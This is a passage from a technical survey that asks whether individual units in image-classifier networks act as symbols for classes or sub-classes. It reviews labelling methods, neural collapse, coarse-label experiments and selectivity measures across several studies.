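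Longer formulas raised the average IoU from 5.9% to 9.9%. Some increase is unavoidable, since a search that allows ten concepts also allows every shorter formula, so an ideal search could never do worse. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the actual search may miss the best formula, and that checking every formula in this setting would take about 2.8 × 10^14 operations. The search keeps only the ten best candidates at each step, which is a particular risk for sub-classes. For example, "apple" and "sliced" might each match a unit too poorly to be kept, even if "apple AND sliced" would match it well.

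### Labels for the whole range of activations

Both methods describe only the top 1% or 0.5% of a unit's activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out. They removed each channel in turn from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. For channels in the last stage, the 100 images that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only 2% of its total effect. The top tenth of the images accounted for 39%, and the top half for 85%.

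La Rosa and colleagues also covered the weaker activations. They divided each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges and searched for a separate formula of three concepts for each range, using the same layer of ResNet-18 as Mu and Andreas. Many formulas for the lowest range were lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". The program produced the same kind of formula for untrained networks, so La Rosa and colleagues treated these formulas as default labels with no specific meaning.

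| Activation range | Average IoU | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest range of activations has the least meaning but the highest overlap score (intersection over union, or IoU). Both this range and common colours cover a large part of every picture, so they overlap a great deal by chance. IoU can rank labels for one unit at one threshold, but a high value alone is not evidence that the unit means anything.

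The lowest range matches no particular concept, roughly as the "off" state of a symbol should. A two-valued unit would rarely have activations in the middle ranges, and those activations would have no concepts of their own. But almost all units in this layer had specific labels in ranges 3 and 4. One unit responded to streets at several levels, with the context becoming more specific as the activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that about 85% had unrelated labels somewhere in their range, though they caution that such judgments are subjective. Mu and Andreas had found unrelated labels at the top of the range in 31% of units.

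Oikarinen and Weng dropped thresholds altogether. They describe a unit's activation as a weighted sum:

activation ≈ w_1 · P(concept 1 | image) + w_2 · P(concept 2 | image) + …

Each P is the probability that the concept is present in the image, and each unit gets at most ten concepts. One unit in the last stage of ResNet-50 had its largest weights on "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled", but at lower activations it responded to dogs and similar animals. Another responded to birds at every activation level, with different types of bird at different levels. This unit has a fairly consistent meaning, but an on/off symbol would lose the information its exact level carries about the type of bird.

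These descriptions are also poorly suited to sub-classes. One version of the method uses ImageNet's class names and broader categories, so it has no terms below the class. The other adds the Network Dissection labels and 6,800 English nouns, and a vision-language model estimates which of them apply to each image. Even if this list contains "apple" and "slice", a weighted sum cannot require both. With a weight of 1 on each word, the formula predicts 2 for a cut apple and 1 for a whole apple or a slice of bread, but a unit for cut apples should give zero for the last two. The list would need "cut apple" as a separate entry, which would be easy to add because the vision-language model accepts phrases.

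### A hierarchy that ends at the class

WordNet, a database of relations between words, arranges categories in levels from narrow to broad, such as husky, canine, mammal and animal. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) uses these levels to look for units that respond to categories broader than the training labels. For each category, it traces the relevant score back through the network to find the regions that matter, then trains a linear classifier to recognise those regions from the layer's activations. It then gives each unit a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that reflects how much adding the unit to various groups of other units improves the classifier.

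Wang, Lee and Qi's main example is a convolutional layer of VGG-19 two layers before the last one. Unit 445 contributed to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal", "carnivore" and "canine", although the network had learned only narrower labels such as "husky". Unit 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car". When they applied the bird classifier to pictures of cars, it responded to the wheels.

The method is harder to apply to sub-classes than to broad categories. Wang, Lee and Qi state that it is not effective for concepts below the classification categories. Its first step traces back from a score, and the network has no score for a sub-class such as "cut apple".

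A high Shapley value also does not mean that a unit represents a category alone, because the measure is designed to include what a unit contributes in combination with others. In a layer from the second-to-last stage of ResNet-50, a classifier for "animal" that used the best 10% of units located birds correctly in 60% of test pictures. With 80% of the units, its success rate rose to 80%. In a late layer of VGG-16, the same increase in units made almost no difference. Information about animals was apparently spread over most of the ResNet-50 layer but concentrated in fewer units of the VGG-16 layer. Neither layer was the last convolutional layer of its network.

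### Concept Induction on a 64-unit dense layer

Network Dissection and formula search need an outline of every concept, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that this mostly limits them to convolutional units. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) avoids outlines by using whole images. It studied a ResNet50V2 that sorted pictures into ten types of scene, including "kitchen", "street" and "skyscraper". The units were in a dense (fully connected) layer of only 64 units, so the results are not direct evidence about the last convolutional layer.

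Concept Induction searches for a description that fits a unit's positive images but not its negative ones. Positive images activate the unit to at least 80% of its maximum, and negative images activate it to at most 20%. Each image comes with a list of the objects it shows, and a program links these objects to an ontology, here a hierarchy of about two million categories from Wikipedia. The search excludes images that activate the unit to between 20% and 80% of its maximum, although these images would show whether the unit is close to two-valued.

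For unit 1, the best description was "crosswalk", which sorted 99.4% of the images correctly. The third-best, "bushes, bush", sorted 99.3% correctly, so the two labels fit the images almost equally well. To test the "crosswalk" label, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for crosswalks and reported that 89% of 186 new pictures activated the unit, compared with 29% of the pictures they had found for other labels. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of its new pictures activated the unit to at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation. Twenty labels met this criterion.

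The published figures do not fit this rule. The maximum activation of unit 1 is 10.90, so a picture would have to reach 8.72 to count as activating it. In a further test with 47 crosswalk pictures, 91% reportedly did, but the median activation was only 4.13, which is impossible if more than half the pictures reached 8.72. The study may have counted any activation above zero. That would explain the results for pictures of other things, where the median activation was exactly zero whenever fewer than half of the pictures "activated" a unit and above zero whenever more than half did. If so, the study confirmed only that most pictures of the named object activate the unit at all, which is a much weaker result.

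The rule also does not account for how the unit responds to other pictures. The label "central reservation" passed with 96% of its pictures activating the unit, although 85% of the other pictures did too. A separate statistical test did compare the two groups, and the label's pictures produced significantly higher activations for 19 of the 20 labels, all except "building".

Unlike the other vocabularies, this one can easily express sub-classes, because it is very large and allows labels that combine two terms. Unit 26 received the label "skyscraper, river". Since "skyscraper" is one of the ten output classes, the unit could represent skyscrapers beside a river, but the label narrowly missed confirmation at 78%. The label "open fireplace, coffee table" was confirmed, and only about 16% of the other pictures activated its unit, the lowest share for any confirmed label. That unit might represent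 living rooms with a fireplace, but testing this would require a comparison with living rooms that have no fireplace. Dalal and colleagues compared against pictures for their other labels, such as crosswalks and saucepans, and a unit for living rooms in general might also pass that test.

A later study, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), again used a dense layer of a ResNet50V2. It compared Concept Induction with labels from GPT-4 and from CLIP-Dissect, which uses a vision-language model to match units to words, and reported a competitive edge for Concept Induction. One of the study's criticisms of CLIP-Dissect is that it may label a unit "zebra" when the right label is "stripe". This kind of error is serious for the sub-class claim because it mislabels a unit for a visual property as a unit for a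 class.

### Distinguishing a class label from a sub-class label

Some common ways of scoring labels cannot tell "apple" from "cut apple" even when both are on the list. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 scoring measures for this kind of weakness. Ten pictures are enough to illustrate the argument. Two show cut apples, three show whole apples and five show other things. One unit responds only to the cut apples, and another responds to all five apples.

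| Unit responds to | Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Pictures fitting the label that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut apples | "cut apple" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cut apples | "apple" | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| All apples | "cut apple" | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| All apples | "apple" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first measure is the share of the unit's active pictures that fit the label. People use it whenever they check a name against a unit's strongest images, as the online workers did for the lamp units. It cannot detect a label that is too broad, because the cut-apple unit gets a perfect score for "apple". The second measure is the share of pictures of the named thing that activate the unit. The all-apples unit gets a perfect score for "cut apple" on this measure, even though the label is too narrow. The confirmation rule in Concept Induction is of this second kind,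 so by that rule alone, the confirmed label "open fireplace, coffee table" could belong to a unit that responds to every living room.

Intersection over union (IoU) penalises a unit both for activating on inputs without the concept and for failing to activate on inputs with it. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures, including IoU, on units from vision and language models by randomly removing half of a concept's positive labels or doubling the number of positives. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. The share of a unit's activations that have the concept's label did not fall for any unit when labels were added. The share of the concept's labelled inputs that activate the unit fell for only 46% of units when labels were removed. IoU fell for 94% of units in one test and almost all in the other, and correlation did slightly better. Only five of the 18 measures passed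 both tests.

Many of the failures involved units that are rarely active. If a unit responds to one picture in several thousand, the pictures that neither activate it nor show the concept dominate measures such as accuracy, so a wrong label hardly changes the result. Any sub-class unit in a classifier with 1,000 classes would be active this rarely. A popular shortcut scores a label on a mixture of top images and random images. It also failed, because the sample contained so many top images that the score behaved much like the first measure and favoured labels that were too broad.

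Oikarinen and colleagues regard their tests as a minimum requirement. A random half of all apples is an imperfect substitute for a sub-class, because cut apples look different from other apples. The researchers repeated the test for broad labels using real categories, and the results were essentially the same. For labels that are too narrow, the closest equivalent would score "cut apple" on units known to respond to all apples.

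### Replacing a unit with its label

Even the best-fitting label may describe a unit poorly. A more demanding test is to predict the unit's activations from the label alone. Oikarinen and Weng did this for the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, using a second vision-language model to estimate how well each label applied to 10,000 new images. They first measured the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Then they fed the predictions into the network in place of the real activations and measured how much the loss changed on each image. On this second score, 0 means that the predictions change the loss as much as a constant average value would, and 1 means that they don't change it.

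| Source of the label | Correlation | Score when replacing the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Weighted sum of class names and broader categories | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Weighted sum with the larger list of nouns | 0.38 | 0.07 |

Replacing a unit's activation with a value computed from a label comes closer than any overlap score to testing whether the unit acts as a symbol. If a unit stood for "cut apple" and the network used it only for that meaning, a value computed from whether a cut apple is present should work in place of the unit's activation. On average, values computed from the best labels caused only about 7% less disturbance than a constant value did.

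Such a low score may have causes other than the label. The vision-language model makes mistakes, the right term may be missing from the list, and a pooled activation depends on how much of the picture an object fills, not just on whether it is present. These figures are also averages over a whole layer, so labels could replace some individual units much more successfully.

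## Networks trained on coarse labels

With some datasets, researchers can test for known sub-classes. They merge the original classes into a few super-classes, train a network on the merged labels only, and check whether the original classes reappear in its late-layer activations. For example, if a network learns "cat or ship" as one class, cats and ships are its sub-classes.

The withheld labels fix the right answer before training begins, so researchers don't have to find a theme in a grid of pictures or rely on a concept list to contain the right term. They can also calculate how well guessing would do. The design can still miss splits that don't match the withheld labels. For example, a network might split "cat or ship" by the colour of the background, which would count as a failure under those labels.

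### Neural collapse

These tests would fail under neural collapse, in which all of a class's last-layer activations gather at one point, the class mean. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 in networks trained past the point where they classified every training image correctly. The class means end up equally far from each other, and the head's weights for each class line up with that class's mean. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) describes this arrangement as provably optimal for standard training objectives.

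Much of the theory of collapse ignores the input images. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) took the inputs into account for a three-layer network trained on squared error. They proved that training still converges to solutions in which the variation within each class vanishes.

Researchers usually measure collapse with the quantity

NC1 = (1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B^†)

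C is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how activations scatter around their class means, and Σ_B describes how the class means scatter around the overall mean. † is a generalised inverse, so NC1 is roughly the scatter within classes divided by the scatter between them, and it approaches zero as collapse proceeds.

But NC1 counts only the scatter along directions in which the class means differ. Suppose the two apple units from the first section place whole apples at (3, 0), cut apples at (0, 3), and all images of a second class at (0, 0). The class means are then (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 0), which differ along the diagonal. Whole and cut apples differ along the line perpendicular to it, so NC1 is exactly 0 even though both units are perfect sub-class units. In a fully collapsed layer, whole and cut apples would both lie at (1.5, 1.5) and NC1 would also be 0, so only the distances between images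 would distinguish the two cases.

*BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports this kind of arrangement in a large model trained on plant and animal images. After extensive training, the model's activations still varied among images of one species, in directions perpendicular to the differences between species. However, unlike an ordinary classifier, the model learns to match images with the text of taxonomic names. It was also trained on far more species than its 768 activations, whereas analyses of collapse usually assume fewer classes than activations.

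Collapse is also far from complete on difficult images. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original experiments the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. Collapse is therefore a weak argument against sub-class units in ImageNet classifiers.

### Ten classes recovered from five labels

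*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* tested whether sub-classes survive in a network that does collapse. The researchers merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained ResNet-18 on these five labels and examined the pooled activations of its last convolutional layer, which feed into the final linear layer. By the end of training, the network made no errors on its training images, and its activations had collapsed into five groups by the usual measures.

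They then computed the average squared distance between activations for every pair of original classes. Images from the same original class stayed closer together than images from different ones. Under complete collapse, two airplanes would be no closer to each other than an airplane and a dog. This grouping by original class appeared early in training, before the five-group structure, and was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

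To measure how much of the original labelling survived, the researchers tried to reconstruct it:

1. For each super-class, they reduced every image's activations to a point on a plane with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar images close together.
2. They sorted the points of each super-class into two clusters and used the ten clusters as new labels.
3. They trained a linear classifier to predict these new labels from the original activations.
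4. They ran it on the CIFAR-10 test images and matched clusters to class names in whichever way gave the highest score.

The classifier was right on more than 93% of test images, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Even random clusters would score about 50%, because the last step picks the best match. The procedure also had to be given the number of sub-classes. Still, 93% is far above chance, so the layer contained almost complete information about a distinction that was not in the training labels.

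Coarse labels and varied images do not produce sub-class structure in every convolutional network. DenseNet-121 behaved like ResNet-18, but VGG-18, a relative of VGG-16, did not separate the merged classes at any stage of training, and the researchers could not explain why. They also tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, and some gave a clearer structure than others.

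Labels also affect how the activations group, even when the labels are arbitrary. In a reverse experiment, the researchers randomly split each of the ten classes in two and trained on the resulting 20 labels. The activations first formed ten groups and later also separated by the arbitrary labels, although the ten-class pattern remained visible.

In ResNet-18, only a small variation survived inside five tight groups. That is enough for a linear classifier, but variation this small is unlikely to reflect symbolic units. A symbolic unit should be near zero for dogs and high for airplanes, and many such units would place the two classes far apart.

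### Sub-classes that look alike

Airplanes and dogs have little in common, but the sub-classes in the claim are varieties or views of one thing. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* therefore repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 with the dataset's official super-classes, which group similar things. This time ResNet-18 kept only some sub-classes apart. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles but separated both from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When the researchers merged the same 100 classes at random, the sub-classes separated much more clearly.

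Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, found the same contrast with ImageNet photographs. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-50 and VGG-16 to predict 13 super-classes, each made up of four ImageNet classes, and then clustered the activations within each super-class. They compared the clusters with the withheld ImageNet classes using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a match no better than chance and 1 for a perfect match. With natural super-classes, the scores were low but above zero in every layer. When they assigned the ImageNet classes to super-classes at random, the scores rose substantially, with the largest increase near the end of the network.

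A possible explanation for these scores is that a network can recognise a super-class either by features that all its members share or by learning separate features for each sub-class and combining them, as in the rule "whole apple OR cut apple". Shared features are enough when the members look alike, but separate features may be the simplest solution when they have nothing in common. An ImageNet class such as "apple" is a natural grouping, so the low scores are more relevant to the claim, although a cut apple may well differ more from a whole one than a crab does from a lobster.

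The match with the withheld classes also depended on the layer. In ResNet-50 it tended to improve with depth and was best at the end. In VGG-16 it was best in the first fully connected layer, just after the last convolutional layer. VGG-16 therefore formed sub-class clusters here, unlike VGG-18 on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different images and examined different layers, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

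Nguyen and Kornblith also trained the same network several times from different random starting weights. The clusters matched the withheld classes about equally well across runs, but in most layers different runs grouped different images together. Agreement between runs was high only in a few cases, such as the last layers of networks trained on random super-classes. For natural super-classes in VGG-16, it tended to be highest in the first convolutional layer, which is closest to the pixels. If the clusters were symbols that any network would learn from these images, repeated runs should produce roughly the same ones.

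Results from networks trained on a handful of labels may not carry over to a network trained on 1,000. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared an AlexNet trained on the usual ImageNet labels with a similar network trained on four broad ones. In the first fully connected layer, the four groups overlapped in the 1,000-label network but occupied separate regions in the four-label network. Coarse labels changed how the layer was organised as well as how finely it divided the images.

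### Hidden sub-classes in real data

In practice, classes are merged unintentionally because the labels are too coarse. A classifier with high overall accuracy can then fail on a sub-class that nobody recorded, a problem called hidden stratification. Nguyen and Kornblith describe a well-known case from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who clustered the activations of a network trained on chest X-rays. Among the images labelled as a collapsed lung, they found a large group that showed a chest drain. Drains treat collapsed lungs, so a network that detects drains recognises patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

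*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of clustering into a method called GEORGE. It trains an ordinary classifier, reduces the dimensions of the penultimate layer's activations, and clusters the images of each class, choosing the number of clusters automatically. It then trains a second network to do well on the worst cluster, but only the first stage bears on the question here. The researchers tested GEORGE on datasets with known sub-classes, on which ordinary classifiers often did badly. For example, a classifier for blond hair was right on 95.7% of all faces but on only 40.3% of those in its worst sub-class.

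In the table, precision is the share of a cluster's images that belong to the sub-class, and recall is the share of the sub-class's images that fall into the cluster. All repeated runs reached at least the listed values for the first four rows, and 70% to 80% of runs did for the last two.

| Sub-class | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds pictured on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
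| Land birds pictured on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Men among blond people | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Benign skin lesions with no coloured patch in the picture | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Benign skin lesions that required a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| The digit 8 among digits from 5 to 9 | 1% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The clusters caught most images of the rare sub-classes but usually included many other images. In the cluster for blond men, as many as 86% of the images could show women. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the same faces using activations from a separate network trained on a very large image collection, precision rose to 0.93. The photographs clearly contain the information needed to distinguish blond men, but images of them did not form a clean group in the classifier's own penultimate layer.

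Part of the separation between sub-classes comes from the classifier's mistakes. Sohoni and colleagues show that if a network is less accurate on one sub-class than on another, the activations of the two must differ to some degree, because the network's output depends only on the activations. For example, a water bird on land may have activations that resemble a land bird's, which sets it apart from other water birds without requiring a unit for "water bird on land". In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, sub-classes separated even without a gap in accuracy, so this explanation does not apply there.

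The skin lesion results come closer to supporting the claim. Roughly half of the benign pictures contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them very easy to classify. A unit that detects the patch would respond to a visible subset of "benign" and raise the score for that class. In most runs, GEORGE also split the pictures without a patch into lesions that had needed a biopsy and lesions that had not. However, GEORGE works on whole activation vectors, and Sohoni and colleagues did not look for a single unit that detects the patch.

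These networks had probably not collapsed. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 in a ResNet-50 on the bird and face datasets and found no strong evidence of collapse during a standard training run, or even after more than three times as many steps. GEORGE therefore shows what a penultimate layer can contain after ordinary training, and the CIFAR-10 experiment remains the main evidence for sub-classes under collapse.

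### From the whole layer to a single unit

In all of these experiments, the activations of a layer taken together distinguish sub-classes after ordinary training, but this implies little about single units. Suppose that whole and cut apples differ by only 0.2 standard deviations on each of 400 units, and that the units vary independently. A threshold on any one unit then sorts about 54% of the pictures correctly, barely better than chance. A linear classifier on all 400 units sorts about 98% correctly, because the differences combine to 0.2 × √400 = 4 standard deviations.

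The clustering studies do not report how well each unit's pooled activation separates airplanes from dogs, or whether its values cluster at two levels. The withheld labels would make both easy to check.

The theoretical part of *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* does reach single units, in a much simpler setting. The inputs are points from four clusters. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 have the label −1. The network has one hidden layer and adds up its units' activations:

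f(x) = Σ_r σ(w_r · x)

Here w_r holds the weights of unit r, and σ(z) equals z³/3 for z between −1 and 1. Training adjusts only these weights. The theorem states that, with high probability, the hidden activations h of two points from cluster 1 end up much closer to each other than to those of a point from cluster 2:

‖h(x_1) − h(x_2)‖ ≪ ‖h(x_1) − h(x_3)‖

where x_1 and x_2 are from cluster 1 and x_3 is from cluster 2.

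In the proof, each unit starts with a small random response to the centre of each cluster. For a cluster with the label +1, training strengthens a positive response and weakens a negative one. A unit that starts out positive for cluster 1 and negative for cluster 2 therefore comes to respond to cluster 1 and hardly at all to cluster 2. With high probability, at least an eighth of the units start this way. Each of these units distinguishes the two sub-classes on its own, so the theorem supports the claim more strongly than the clustering results do.

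The units that separate clusters 1 and 2 are still doubtful symbols. Which units these are depends on chance, and units that start out positive for both clusters come to respond to both. Under the label −1 the signs are reversed, so a unit that starts out negative for cluster 3 develops a strong negative response to it. Because a unit's starting responses to the four centres are independent, many of the units that separate clusters 1 and 2 will also respond to an unrelated cluster from the other class.

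The assumptions are also far from realistic for image classifiers. The cluster centres must be at right angles to each other. The proof covers only a limited period of training, well before any collapse, in which every unit stays within the cubic part of σ. The number of training examples may not exceed the cube root of the number of input values, which would allow about 53 training images for colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks.

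*Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors* measured single units in a trained image classifier. Its network, described earlier, had five units in the penultimate layer for each of the 20 super-classes of CIFAR-100. The units were in a fully connected layer after the pooling step, so the experiment did not examine the last convolutional layer. The five units of a group compete through a function called GSMax:

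a_i = e^(s_i) / (1 + e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_5))

Each s is the input to one unit of the group, and a_i is the resulting activation. The five activations always add up to less than 1, so if one is close to 1, the others must be close to 0. The network then takes the largest of the five as the evidence for the super-class. This builds an OR rule into the head, because any one active unit is enough.

To score the units, the researchers found the most active unit in the correct group for each test image and named each unit after the sub-class that activated it most often. They compared the results with those from the same architecture without GSMax and from an AlexNet-style network trained with full supervision. They also tested on a small set of ImageNet pictures with 66 sub-classes in ten super-classes.

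| | CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet set |
|---|---|---|
| Single units, with GSMax | 44.0% | 35.4% |
| Single units, without GSMax | 22.5% | 9.8% |
| Chance level given in the study | 20.0% | 17.3% |
| AlexNet-style network, full supervision | 50.3% | 47.2% |

With GSMax, single units recovered the hidden classes almost as well as the AlexNet-style network. Without it, they did about as well as chance on CIFAR-100. The improvement thus came from competition between the units, which ordinary training on the same labels did not produce.

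The researchers named the units and scored them on the same test images, which inflates both networks' scores. The reported 9.8% is also lower than the described procedure allows. A unit's most common sub-class always accounts for at least an average share of its images, so at least 50 images per super-class must be correct, or 500 of 3,300 (about 15%). The published scores probably also count images that the network put in the wrong super-class. If so, the stated chance level is too high, and only the comparison between the two networks is informative.

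The layer may still have contained information about sub-classes despite the low score without GSMax. The score is at chance if the same unit in a group is the most active for every image of "aquatic mammals", even if the other four units respond differently to beavers and dolphins. On the same super-classes, the clustering of ResNet-18 activations did separate some sub-classes. Together, the two results suggest that ordinary training can preserve some of the difference between sub-classes in a layer without assigning it to single units, though the results came from different networks and layers.

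Ordinary training can make units switch off for whole classes. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units on four image datasets until they reached neural collapse. After training, between 24% and 56% of the units in the last hidden layer were completely silent for an average class, compared with between 3% and 14% at an intermediate stage. Most of these units were active for other classes. On the three datasets with ten classes, 51% to 79% of the units in the layer were silent for at least one class but not for all, as were all but one of the units on CIFAR-100.

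This on/off pattern looks more symbolic than a graded response, but it follows the training labels. A unit that is inactive for an entire class is inactive for every sub-class in it, so its activity cannot distinguish them. A sub-class unit would have to be inactive for one part of a class and active for another, and Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto did not test for this.

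## Statistics of how selectively a unit responds

A unit that does not respond to some classes may respond to many others, or to only part of one class. Researchers use a large set of labelled images to measure how selectively the unit responds to one class. They use several formulas, and the same unit can score close to the maximum on one and close to zero on another.

The class selectivity index compares averages. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted it from neuroscience:

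index = (m_top − m_rest) / (m_top + m_rest)

Here m_top is the unit's mean activation for the class with the highest mean, and m_rest is its mean over all other classes. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, when all classes have the same mean, to 1, when only one class activates the unit.

Precision and recall are defined for a unit as they were for a cluster of images, but with the cluster replaced by the images that activate the unit above a chosen threshold. Many studies compute only precision, and only for the 60 or 100 images that activate the unit most strongly.

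The strictest measure is the localist test. A unit passes if every image of one class activates it more than any image of any other class. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) added a graded version called top-class selectivity, which is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than every image from the other classes. A score of 100% means the unit passes the localist test.

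### Scores for an ideal sub-class unit

Suppose a fifth of all apple pictures show cut apples. A unit's activation is 50 for every cut apple, 0 for every whole apple, and 1 on average over the other classes. Its mean for "apple" is 10, so its index is (10 − 1)/(10 + 1), or 0.82. With a threshold of 25, its recall for "apple" is only 20%. These scores make the unit look like a poor apple detector, even though it detects cut apples well.

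A much less precise unit could have the same index and recall. An average response of 1 over the other classes could come from a response of 1 to every image, or from a response of 50 to 2% of the images and 0 to the rest. In the second case, with 1,000 classes of equal size, about 100 unrelated images activate the unit at 50 for every image of a cut apple that does. The precision is then 1%, but the index is still 0.82 and the recall 20%.

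Even a unit with high recall can have a selectivity index near 1 and low precision. Consider a unit that fires on 80% of the images in one ImageNet class and on 1% of the images in the other 999 classes. If each class has 100 images, the unit fires on 80 images from its preferred class and 999 from the others, so its precision is 80/1,079, or about 7%. If it always fires at the same strength, its index is (0.80 − 0.01)/(0.80 + 0.01), or 0.98.

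With sub-class labels, researchers could recompute every measure for "cut apple" instead of "apple". As in the earlier comparison of these two labels, a unit for cut apples reaches 100% on both precision and recall only with the narrower label. The table gives the other two measures for two ideal units. One has an activation of 50 for cut apples, the other has 50 for all apples, and each has 0 for everything else.

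| Measure | Cut-apple unit, scored for "apple" | All-apples unit, scored for "apple" | Cut-apple unit, scored for "cut apple" | All-apples unit, scored for "cut apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Top-class selectivity | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Even with the finer labels, the index is nearly the same for both units, because whole apples make up less than 0.1% of the images it compares cut apples with. Comparing cut apples only with whole apples gives an index of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. Datasets with merged classes, such as "cat or ship", already have the labels needed for this comparison. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* states that it examined selectivity only for classes.

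### How many classes activate a unit

*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* used a different index. For each unit, it took the 100 image crops with the highest activations and counted the classes they came from:

index = (N − M) / (N − 1)

N is the number of crops and M is the number of classes they come from. If all 100 crops come from one class, the index is 1. One hundred crops drawn at random from 1,000 equally large classes would come from about 95 of them, giving an index of about 0.05.

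The study applied this to VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. The first layers had almost no class-selective units. In the third layer, about 5% of the units were quite selective. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the 512 units had an index above 0.6, which means they were selective for fewer than 40 classes, and 20% of the units were selective for fewer than 20.

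These units are far more selective than chance, but most are probably too broad to be sub-class units. If 100 crops come from 19 classes, each class contributes about five on average, whereas nearly all the crops for a cut-apple unit should come from "apple". Sub-class labels would barely improve this index, because the all-apples unit would have M = 2 and an index of 0.99. Researchers would therefore need to look at how the crops divide between cut and whole apples.

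*Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also started from the 100 images that activated each unit most strongly. Its score divides how evenly these images are spread over the classes by how concentrated they are in a few, so a high score means that a unit responds to many classes. The average score was 0.53 and the highest was 0.63, so the typical unit was not much more selective than the least selective one. The paper found fewer mixed units in the deeper layers of VGG-16, and units in the same layer differed more with depth in the classes they responded to.

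### Measured selectivity in AlexNet

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, had already objected to relying on the images that activate a unit most. They looked instead for grandmother cells in a strict sense, units that fire strongly on all members of a class and on nothing else. They measured this with average precision, which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

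One study tested the 256 channels of conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, on pictures of objects from 20 classes, and recorded each channel's maximum activation. A few channels resembled grandmother cells, but telling most classes apart required several channels. This result is stronger evidence against units for whole classes than against units for sub-classes. A unit that responded to every sitting cat and nothing else would also have a low average precision for "cat", because it would miss all the other cats.

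Gale and colleagues compared several measures on the same units. They ran about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They analysed 233 channels of conv5, 2,738 units of the fully connected layer fc6 and 2,239 of the next layer, fc7. The table gives the average scores, including the index for the class with the second-highest mean.

| Layer | Precision in the top 100 images | Index, highest class | Index, second-highest class | Top-class selectivity |
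|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 9.6% | 0.49 | 0.46 | below 0.25% |
| fc6 | 12.1% | 0.84 | 0.82 | below 0.25% |
| fc7 | 15.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 | below 0.25% |

No unit in these layers passed the localist test. The selectivity index is fairly high for a unit's first class, but almost as high for its second. For example, one fc7 unit had an index of 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", while the most common class among the 100 images that activated it most was "orangutan", with 14 images. This is probably because many units are inactive for most images, which makes their overall mean activation so low that a few strong responses can raise a class's mean far above it.

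The precision figures are the most useful for testing the sub-class claim. AlexNet classified about 720 images per class correctly, so a variety that makes up a fifth of a class has about 144 images. Those images would fill the top 100 of a unit for that variety, giving it a precision near 100%. The average precision in conv5 was 9.6%, so at most about a tenth of the channels could have a precision of 95% or more. Units for common sub-classes must therefore be a small minority in this layer, if they exist at all. Units for rare varieties could be more numerous, because a variety with only 20 images can fill at most 20 of the 100 places.

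Top-class selectivity sets a second limit, because a unit that perfectly detected a sub-class would score at least that sub-class's share of its class, which is 20% for the cut-apple unit. The highest score in any hidden layer was well under 10%, so none of these units perfectly detected a sub-class that made up a tenth or more of its class.

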